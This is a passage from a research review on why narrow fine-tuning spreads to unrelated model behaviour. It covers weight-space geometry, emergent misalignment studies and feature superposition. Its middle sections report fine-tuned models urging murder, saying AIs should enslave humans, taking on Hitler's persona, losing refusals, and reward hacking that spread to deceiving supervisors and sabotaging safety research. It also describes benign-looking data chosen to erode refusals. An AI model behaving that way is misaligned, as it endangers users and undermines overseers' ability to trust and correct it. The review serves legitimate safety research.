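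At the top end of that range, the subspaces coincide, so A and B are the same population and a change learned on A ought to carry over to B. This is ordinary generalisation, so it is less alarming than it looks. The intermediate cases are more useful for understanding unwanted spillover.

A second set of experiments tested whether inputs far from the training examples are less affected. Both populations were centred on the same point, but the researchers spread B out increasingly widely. Spillover on B grew with the distance. Distance alone therefore doesn't protect an input, though the result is partly a consequence of using a linear model, where the same weight change shifts the output more for larger inputs. The experiment also doesn't rule out other measures of input similarity as predictors. In a linear model the Jacobian is the input itself, so the angle between inputs might predict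 spillover about as well as the overlap does.

The distance the weights moved predicted spillover poorly. With 100 fine-tuning examples, penalizing this movement kept the attention model much closer to its original weights, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

The theorem and experiments cover settings much simpler than a chatbot. The theorem assumes squared error, whereas language models train on log-probabilities and never fit their examples exactly. The largest model in the experiments had a single attention layer. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theory as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, and say it still needs testing on real language models.

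The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, and a larger space is more likely to contain a harmless one. Suppose we add a second example to the three-weight model, the input (0,1,0) with target 0, which the model already gets right. The tangent space now includes the direction (0,1,0), which has no effect on (1,0,1), so γ falls to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. But the weights now end at (1,0,0), and the actual spillover on (1,0,1) rises to 0.5, four times its previous value.

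This problem would arise quickly in language models. Every token in the vocabulary counts as a separate output, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 2,000 one-word cooking answers could give the tangent space up to 200 million dimensions. A space that large is bound to contain a direction that is almost harmless.

### Updates that bend

In the spillover bound, bending is an error to keep under control, but Springer and colleagues make it central to their explanation of why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. They cite an experiment in which removing a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% made almost no difference. If safety depends on so few directions, an update for an unrelated task might well start out at right angles to all of them, but it may not stay that way.

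Suppose a fine-tuning task has the loss

L(x, y) = (x − 1)²/2 + xy

Here x and y are two weights. Learning the task mostly requires increasing x. The other weight, y, is protected, and moving it away from 0 does harm equal to y²/2. Training starts at (0,0) with a step size of 0.1.

The gradient is (x − 1 + y, x), which at the start equals (−1, 0). It has no y component at all, and the first step goes to (0.1, 0). At that point the gradient is (−0.9, 0.1), so the second step goes to (0.19, −0.01). The protected weight has moved, even though the update began at exactly right angles to it. The term xy is responsible, since a change in x alters the slope along y. After five steps y is −0.09, and after ten it is −0.37. The harm grows about 16-fold between those two points. (This loss has no lowest point, so the example is only useful for the first few steps.)

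Springer and colleagues call their general version the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

- The protected behaviour is sensitive to a small number of directions in weight space, and strongly so.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is nearly at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them.

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which gives the KL divergence between the model's old and new answers after a small change in the weights, roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ. For the path, they expand gradient descent with very small steps:

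θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the initial gradient, H the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and t the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). If g has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second can still have one. Let b be the size of that component of Hg, weighted by sensitivity. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows as bt²/2, and the harm as b²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, as in the toy case, though with steps that large the close match was partly luck. The paper's own statement of the fourth-power law has an extra sensitivity factor, which its formal definition of b already includes.

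The fourth-power law holds only early in training. It is consistent with reports of models that seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly, but so are many other curves, and Springer and colleagues didn't measure the exponent. If the gradient directly overlapped with the sensitive directions, harm would grow as t², which is faster than t⁴ at first.

Springer and colleagues also argue that existing defences can't stop the drift, which seems too strong. In the toy case, removing the y component from every gradient, not just the first, would keep y at exactly zero. Repeated projection like this fails only if the sensitive directions change as the weights move. They say the directions do change, so the thing to measure is how fast.

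The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. After fine-tuning, each model received 520 harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
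| 100 general instructions chosen by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The gradient-based selection found harmless instructions that affect the model much as harmful examples do. With full fine-tuning, these instructions damaged Llama almost as much as openly harmful data did. The same 100 maths problems badly damaged Qwen's refusals but barely affected Llama's, so the content of the data can't fully explain the damage.

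To connect this with geometry, the researchers calculated ΔᵀFΔ for each finished update, with F estimated from 100 safe answers. In full fine-tuning, this overlap score was higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the benign ones. However, it did not distinguish the instructions chosen by gradient, and it showed no clear relation to harm under LoRA. The score also grows with the size of the update, so it doesn't measure direction alone. The researchers didn't measure the bending because the calculation needed too much compute. They therefore have some evidence that updates which damage refusals move the weights along sensitive directions, but hardly any that curvature turned the updates toward those directions.

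*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. The weights drifted steadily along directions associated with dangerous answers, and the model's safety score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. Direct overlap between the training updates and those directions would also produce a steady drift, so this result doesn't settle whether the weights follow a curved path.

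### What a given movement costs

Curvature matters in another way, which has better support. Suppose fine-tuning has already moved the weights by Δ. How much of what the model learned in pretraining has it lost? Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the fact that long pretraining leaves the pretraining loss nearly flat to first order. The increase in that loss is then approximately

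½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction of Δ. The spillover formula ½ΔᵀKΔ and the safety formula ½ΔᵀFΔ have the same structure. In each of them, a short movement in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a long one in an insensitive direction. If κ is 100 times larger, moving a tenth as far costs just as much.

Watts and colleagues tested this by pretraining a model with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. This favours flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do less harm. After fine-tuning on code, the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model rose by 0.5 with ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 with SAM, for the same performance on code. The SAM model had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and Watts and colleagues attribute the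 improvement to this rather than to a smaller change in the weights.

The effect was smaller in a model with a billion parameters that used SAM only in a late stage of pretraining. Forgetting fell by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems and by 22% on another, but didn't fall after fine-tuning on music data.

The quadratic formula also usually overestimated the damage, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. Still, the experiments deliberately changed the curvature, and forgetting changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets.

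This κ describes the pretraining loss and determines how much that loss increases when the parameters move. The Alignment Instability Condition uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which affects the direction the parameters move in, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

### Are models safe inside a basin?

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, moved a trained model's weights along straight lines and recorded its benchmark scores. In most random directions, the scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The researchers call the region where scores stay nearly constant a basin. Pretraining creates a wide basin for basic language abilities, and later training creates smaller ones inside it for particular abilities such as maths, coding and safety. Larger models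 have larger basins. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning that stays inside a basin should preserve the model's existing abilities.

Part of this is true by definition, since a basin is the region where the scores hold up. Whether fine-tuning stays inside the basin depends on its direction. In the worst directions the researchers could find, performance fell almost at once. They also call data "benign" only if it resembles what the model originally trained on. Even Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions, doesn't qualify, and the landscape along its fine-tuning direction was narrower and sharper. A set of 2,000 terse cooking answers would hardly qualify either.

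Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, using a technique called randomised smoothing. In its standard form, it starts from the model's average score p when every weight receives random noise of standard deviation s. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance ‖Δ‖, the average score under the same noise is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 90%, a movement of length s leaves at least 61%, and a movement of 2s leaves at least 24%. That is a short distance. In a model with a billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 31,600s. So a model can tolerate enormous random disturbances and still have a guarantee that covers only tiny deliberate ones, which fits a landscape that is level in most directions and steep in a few.

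The spillover bound covers any change in the model's outputs, while the basin results mostly measure benchmark scores, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so a model's confidence in the right answer can drop from 95% to 60% without changing its score. Chen and colleagues found level basins in these scores, but the model's probabilities changed smoothly throughout. A model trained on terse cooking answers could therefore stay inside the basin, with no drop in its score on a tax-law benchmark, and still show spillover by giving shorter, blunter tax advice.

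The disagreement over safety is more substantial. If refusals have their own basin, ordinary fine-tuning should stay inside it often enough for developers to find the theory reassuring. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen on 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42. Chen and colleagues could reply that the data weren't benign in their sense, or that the update left the safety basin. Either reply would reconcile the result with the theory but leave developers with little protection, since data that contain nothing harmful would not necessarily be benign.

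### Trajectory lock-in

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, casts further doubt on using the distance a model's weights move as a measure of safety. Its abstract reports that models whose weights had moved equally far could differ widely in how well they kept their broader abilities. The paper also compares progress on a narrow task with the loss of broader abilities during training. Under fixed training conditions, runs with different stabilising methods all followed roughly the same curve, a pattern the abstract calls trajectory lock-in. Many of these methods only changed how fast a model moved along the curve, so a developer who adds one and sees less damage may simply have a model that has learned less of the task.

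This supports Awasthi and colleagues' conclusion that limiting movement isn't enough. It also weakens the case for using the basin results to set a safe radius, measured in plain distance, at which a developer should stop. But the damage was avoidable. Runs left the curve when their updates turned towards directions of lower curvature, and they kept more of their broader abilities at the same training performance. In the three-weight model, the slightly longer route to (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) also avoids the damage. The spillover theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem covers only plain gradient descent.

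The trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones also depends on the starting model. Watts and colleagues compared models at equal performance on the new task and found that those starting in flatter regions of the loss landscape had forgotten less. A developer can therefore improve the trade-off before fine-tuning begins.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, also from ICML 2026, studies the reverse kind of forgetting, in which a model loses its fine-tuned behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the very small language model Pythia-70M, then resumed training on pretraining data until the new behaviour disappeared. They split the damage from each step into a first-order part, which depends on whether the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients conflict, and a second-order part, which comes from curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning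 data was more concentrated, and it could erase the new behaviour even when the gradients didn't conflict. So narrow training can produce behaviour that is itself fragile. This result again concerns how much damage a movement does, here a movement back towards the original model, and doesn't show that the path bends towards a protected direction.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) offers another explanation for why harmless data can partly undo what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. It argues that the model reverts along a persistent direction set by the early dynamics of its training. If so, fine-tuning may sometimes weaken safety even if its path doesn't bend, because an update could point partly along that direction from the first step.

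## Experiments in which narrow training changed unrelated behaviour

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained on one kind of harmful answer began to give quite different kinds, often to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The theory so far explains why training on a narrow task is likely to change a model's other answers, but it doesn't predict how they will change. For example, a model trained on bad code might just become less competent at every task.

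Betley, Tan and colleagues made the discovery by accident, according to their conference slides, *Emergent Misalignment*. For a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. The model answered "No" when they asked whether it was aligned with human values.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that had a security hole and no comment warning the user. They had removed every mention of security from the requests. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the machine full access to the copy.

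The tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored user might try. It told a user who was fed up with their husband that having him killed "could be a fresh start". Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. Across the eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they clearly went against human values. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

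GPT-4o also graded the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted those with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. According to the paper's supplementary information, the alignment prompt opens with a statement that the model under test might be harmful to humans, which could lead the grader to give lower alignment scores. When the researchers tested the grader on a different model instructed to be either evil or helpful, it distinguished between the two. They also read samples themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, though they found some grading failures.

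With only eight questions, a single question can greatly change the overall rate. Suppose a model gave misaligned answers 80% of the time to two of them and never to the other six. Its overall rate would be 20%, and replacing one of those two with a question that never drew a misaligned answer would halve it. A referee raised this problem in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, noting that on 48 further questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, had a much higher rate on those questions, and that the exact size of the effect mattered less than its existence. They had also found marked differences between the insecure-code models and the controls on two large public benchmarks, one for repeating common falsehoods and one for unethical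 choices in text-based games. These results show that the effect isn't an artefact of the eight questions, but the rate on those questions still isn't a meaningful estimate of how the model would behave with ordinary users.

The rate also depends heavily on the model. On the eight questions, it was about 50% for GPT-4.1, but very low for the older GPT-3.5 and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This is partly why Betley and Warncke's team call the effect emergent, a word machine-learning researchers use for abilities that appear only in larger models.

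To see when the change happens, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it every ten steps. Sampled answers are an imprecise measure when few of them are misaligned, so they also tracked the probabilities the model gave to particular answers. One test gave the model the start of an answer about the unwanted husband, "You could consider hiring a", and compared the probabilities of "therapist" and "hitman". Models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code changed in similar ways for about 40 steps. After that, the misaligned options kept gaining probability in the insecure-code models but levelled off or fell in the secure-code models. The models had begun to learn the coding task before this split and kept improving after it, so a developer couldn't rely on stopping early to teach the task without causing misalignment.

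### What the controls rule out

To check whether any fine-tuning on code would have this effect, the researchers trained other models on secure code in almost the same way. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so something about the insecure answers must matter.

Betley and Warncke's team also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either. This rules out the explanation that the code alone caused the misalignment, for example through a link in the training text between hacking vocabulary and wickedness. The team concludes that the effect depends on the intent an answer implies. A security hole looks malicious when the user didn't ask for one, but not when a teacher requested it.

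The control is better evidence for what it rules out than for the conclusion that perceived intent matters. The referee suggested that the educational requests might act as a strong benign cue, with no role for perceived intent. The result could also reflect smaller weight changes, since a model asked for insecure code is already fairly likely to write some and each training step therefore changes the weights less. Comparing the two sets of weight updates, matched for size, would help separate these explanations.

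The comparison with jailbreak-trained models tests another possible explanation, that training on insecure code had merely removed GPT-4o's refusals. Jailbreak training fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests. Models trained this way did comply, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions far less often than the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they told bored users to take old medicines. The referee still argued that the result was unsurprising, given earlier work on a single direction for refusal in a model's activations. The researchers answered that refusal concerns misuse by a malicious user, whereas their models misbehaved without one. The controls support the researchers on this point, because the loss of refusals and malicious behaviour each occurred largely without the other.

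Another deflationary explanation is more consistent with this control. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes an informal experiment in which GPT-4o judged whether answers came from a person or a language model. It rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human than the original model's. On this view, fine-tuning removed the assistant's polish, so the model produced the range of things people say online, including unpleasant ones. This would explain rude or boastful answers well, but it is a weaker explanation for advice to hire a hitman, which few people would give a stranger. GPT-4o may also have treated any departure from its own style as a sign that a person wrote the answer.

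Safety training might also cause the effect, by teaching a model a sharp concept of bad behaviour that later training can activate. To test this, Betley and Warncke's team fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only learned to continue text. After fine-tuning, the models answered everything with code, so the team placed each question inside a small web program for them to complete. The model trained on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers than the one trained on secure code. These answers were harder to score, because a program that greets the user with an invitation to join a cult could count either as insecure code or as misalignment that had spread beyond code. The researchers raised the coherence cut-off from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers contained more than bad code.

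The slides also report results for base models. When the conversation's labels presented the model as an assistant talking to a user, 58.2% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 2.6% for the secure-code model. When the labels presented two numbered users instead, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. The same insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often under the assistant label, so the training seems to have attached the bad behaviour mainly to that role. The slides also report that putting insecure examples in the prompt, without any training, did not reproduce the effect.

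If safety training isn't needed, the tendency must come from pretraining, and most pretraining text comes from the web. That text includes decades of stories about murderous computers and a good deal of discussion by people who write malicious code. One way to test whether such material matters is to repeat the experiment on a model trained without it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. The model was taught to converse without modern chat transcripts, and the paper raises the question of how much of our knowledge about language models is really knowledge about the web. If fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area makes talkie broadly harmful too, then neither the web nor modern chatbot transcripts can be necessary for the effect. Fiction about hostile machines could still be a cause,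 because the play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, appeared in 1920. So could the many quack doctors and ordinary villains in older books.

### Numbers, bad advice and rewards

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and Warncke's team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences. The results often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The new models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training data, with a few random numbers in front and a request for a short comma-separated reply. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in any format.

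Answer format also affected the insecure-code models. Asking for answers in Python raised the misalignment rate in every one tested, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. The tangent kernel would lead us to expect this, but it makes the headline rates harder to interpret. The plain questions can fail to reveal a tendency towards misalignment, and the questions that ask for Python are less clearly unrelated to the training.

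Insecure code was a rather poor way to produce the effect in open models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it misaligned the coding version of Qwen but not the standard chat version, and that only 67% of the resulting answers were coherent. The team replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In a talk, Soligo (2025) explains that GPT-4o listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions about each, and gave every question one subtly wrong answer and one correct answer, so that each harmful dataset had a matching control. Training on the wrong answers instead of insecure code raised misalignment from 6% to 40% and coherence from 67% to 99%. It also affected models with only half a billion parameters and models trained with the smallest possible LoRA addition. The effect had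 therefore been nearly absent in small models partly because of the choice of training data, although larger models still tended to have higher rates.

In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and Warncke's team quote rates that Chua and colleagues measured in 2025 with subtly harmful advice in other subjects:

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 48% | not given |
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
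| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

Higher rates of misalignment don't necessarily mean broader spillover. The standard test questions mostly invite opinions and advice, so they are more like the training data of a model trained on bad advice than that of a model trained on code. For example, recommending old pills to a bored user is close to the training task for a model trained on bad medical advice, but surprising from a model trained only on Python. The code experiments therefore show weaker misalignment than the advice experiments, but on questions less similar to the training data.

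Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most systematic comparison of training subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each of eight subjects, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the models with 44 questions and a stricter grader, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. They also read samples from every model they called misaligned.

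Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers never did. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than blatant ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the model simply learns to be outrageous. The grading may explain part of that difference, because the rubric treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on blatant errors gave more of them. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which is consistent with the base-model results. That version already scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, mostly because it gave dangerous answers to vulnerable users.

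A language model wrote nearly all of these datasets, often after being told to give bad answers. The fine-tuned models might therefore have been copying a general tendency towards bad behaviour that was present throughout the text. Wang and colleagues tested this on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for wrong answers about code, health, law or cars instead of giving it answers to copy. Misalignment grew during training, and grew most in a version without safety training. Because a score carries far less information than a full answer, the researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. Their reasoning seems right, but the models also became less coherent later in training, and the results come from the last checkpoint with at most 5% incoherent answers.

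Data written by people had a much weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on incorrect human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This may be the most important limit on the results in this section. Mistakes in real data are mixed and accidental, and they don't all suggest the same kind of careless or hostile author, as mistakes a model was told to make do.

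Real datasets also contain good examples. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment appeared only once at least 75% of the code was insecure, but for medical advice 25% bad answers was enough. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), the senior researcher on the insecure-code work, suggests that training pushes the model towards malice in one domain and nothing counteracts this elsewhere. This could explain the effect of mixing, since good answers could counteract the push, as the correctly labelled 9s did in the digit network.

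### Lost refusals and cheating on tests

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or a category called safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including bias, privacy and medical or legal questions. Compliance spread beyond the target area in both models, and it spread further after training on safety than after training on cybersecurity. It was most likely to spread to areas that the models represented similarly to the target area in their early layers.

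Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured whether models complied with requests they should refuse, which is closer to a jailbreak under the distinction that Betley and Warncke's team drew. It is still spillover, and developers may be more likely to cause this kind, since a company might well want a security assistant that refuses less.

Reward hacking is another realistic source. It means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. A model can learn it during reinforcement learning without anyone intending it to. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that the company used for real training. The model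 learned to cheat, and it then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. Evans says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, that the model tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers let it work as a coding agent in a real codebase for that research.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also examined reward hacking on real coding tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, which in their paper means malicious or unethical answers to the 44 test questions. A model can give decent answers to those questions and still deceive its supervisors while working on tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore found that cheating spread to other misconduct in technical tasks, but they differ on how far it spread beyond that. Their training also differed, since the Anthropic team had deliberately taught its model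 about cheating beforehand.

### Different behaviour behind the same rate

If a model trained to reward hack can pass one misalignment test and fail another, a single misalignment rate is a poor summary of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the form of misalignment differed with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommended harmful things.

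Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure such differences. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and anti-human sentiment, and each behaviour has its own scoring rules. Checking whether an answer contains a specific false claim is a clearer task for a grader than judging how well the answer fits human values.

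The benchmark also defines emergent misalignment more narrowly. Fine-tuning must have caused the behaviour, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training subject, and the change must not come from a loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues therefore score the same items before and after fine-tuning and drop any that overlap with the training data. For example, a request for malware doesn't count for a model trained on insecure code. Two graders from different companies score every answer, and separate tests measure coherence, refusals and general ability.

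In a study that tested for misalignment with the EMERGE prompts, researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets using a single procedure. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same training prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. The controls were useful because many EMERGE prompts are meant to provoke bad behaviour and could have done so without the fine-tuning on bad answers. Models with nearly the same rate of misalignment on the original eight questions had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the smaller differences between profiles may be due to chance.

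The paper also cites other evidence that the older rates depend on how they were measured. Dickson found in 2025 that they vary greatly with the format of the response. Gupta and colleagues found in 2026 that regrading identical outputs with a different grader or cut-off changes the rate substantially, and that the usual method can mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment. The comparison between GPT-4o at 0% and its insecure-code version at 20% still holds, because the same grader scored both and the controls behaved differently. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. If one model has a 40% rate and another has a 20% rate, but the questions and graders differed, the rates are weak evidence of which model is worse.

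### Spread without harmful examples

The mathematics of a gradient step doesn't distinguish harmful habits from harmless ones, so harmless habits should spread too. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for species of birds. The model then began to answer questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

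The model could have learned either to use old names for birds or to write like someone from the 1800s, since the fine-tuning data fit both equally well. In many of its answers, it wrote like someone from the 1800s. This is again a choice between a rule and a shared tendency, but here the tendency also affects which facts and opinions the model states. For example, the model gave opinions about technology that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

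Harmless examples can produce a harmful model through the same mechanism. The researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his fondness for Wagner's music. No single answer was harmful or identified him, but a model trained on them took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, concludes that filtering out harmful examples one at a time isn't enough, because a model can combine what individually harmless examples imply.

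*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes how this kind of failure can arise without a hidden character. The researchers trained models on behaviour that is right in one setting and tested them in another where the same behaviour is wrong. To take an invented example, a hospital assistant trained to share a patient's records with the doctor treating them might also share them with the patient's employer. For privacy, misalignment in the second setting rose from 0.2–2.4% before training, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2% afterwards. For gender equality, it rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. For physical safety, the Qwen models got much worse, while the Llama models, which had often failed before training, got worse by at most 6.3 percentage points. Because the researchers chose test settings in which the trained behaviour would be wrong, these figures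 show how often models can misapply good behaviour, but they don't show a general turn towards harm.

Good behaviour may spread as well. The models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on recipes became better at following other requests, and Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples could reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. Showing that narrow training makes an already well-behaved model better in general is harder. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 0% of the time before any fine-tuning, so training on good advice could not improve its score. A test for this kind of transfer needs situations that are far from the subject of the training and in which the original model often falls short, such as admitting a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026) addresses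 how to make good behaviour spread.

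## How features that overlap are strengthened together

Insecure code and bad medical advice have little in common on the surface, but models trained on either gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that a network stores the concepts behind these behaviours in overlapping directions, so training that strengthens one of them strengthens the others too.

### More concepts than dimensions

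Feature directions overlap because networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks, but cautioned that it was unclear how much of the result would carry over to real models.

Suppose each feature has a direction fᵢ of length 1 and is present in the current text with strength aᵢ. The activations h are then the sum of aᵢfᵢ over all the features. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product with its direction:

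fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so adding 10 along one feature raises another's reading by 3 if their cosine is 0.3, and by 0.5 if it is 0.05. If the cosine is negative, the reading falls.

Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, point out that the chance of two features being active together falls with the square of how often each is active. If two unrelated features each appear on one token in 1,000, both appear on about one token in a million.

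Gemma 3 1B's layers have 1,152 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two features probably isn't just a result of fitting many features into the space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where concepts share dimensions because they are related. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that a network can arrange features that often occur together so that their overlap reinforces the signal. If people who give reckless advice also tend to write with contempt for others, overlapping directions for recklessness and contempt would help a model predict their text.

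### What a gradient step strengthens

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) use the gradient to show that strengthening one feature strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. The reason can be seen in a single layer, where a weight matrix W turns an input x into activations h = Wx. Suppose the training loss would fall if the reading of feature i were higher.

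That reading is fᵢ · Wx, and its gradient with respect to W is the matrix fᵢxᵀ. A step of size s therefore adds s fᵢxᵀ to the weights. On another input x′, the activations change by s(x · x′)fᵢ, and the reading of feature j changes by

s (x · x′)(fᵢ · fⱼ)

If the step raises the trained feature by 10 on the training input, a feature with a cosine of 0.3 to it rises by 3, even if the training example is unrelated to that second feature. On a prompt for which x · x′ is half as large, the two features rise by 5 and 1.5. The tangent kernel for one layer is the product of the similarity between features, which determines which other behaviours get stronger, and the similarity between prompts, which determines where they do.

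The many layers after this one in a chatbot may not pass on the extra 3. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that networks must suppress small interference in order to compute with overlapping features. It fits an exponent to a network's response to small disturbances. An exponent of 2 means that the network can't favour all feature directions over the directions between them, and a higher exponent means that it suppresses more of the weak readings. The exponent for language models was about 2.3. This could be an underestimate, because the exponent fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions were tilted away from the features, to a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine arithmetic may therefore overstate spillover, especially from slight overlaps.

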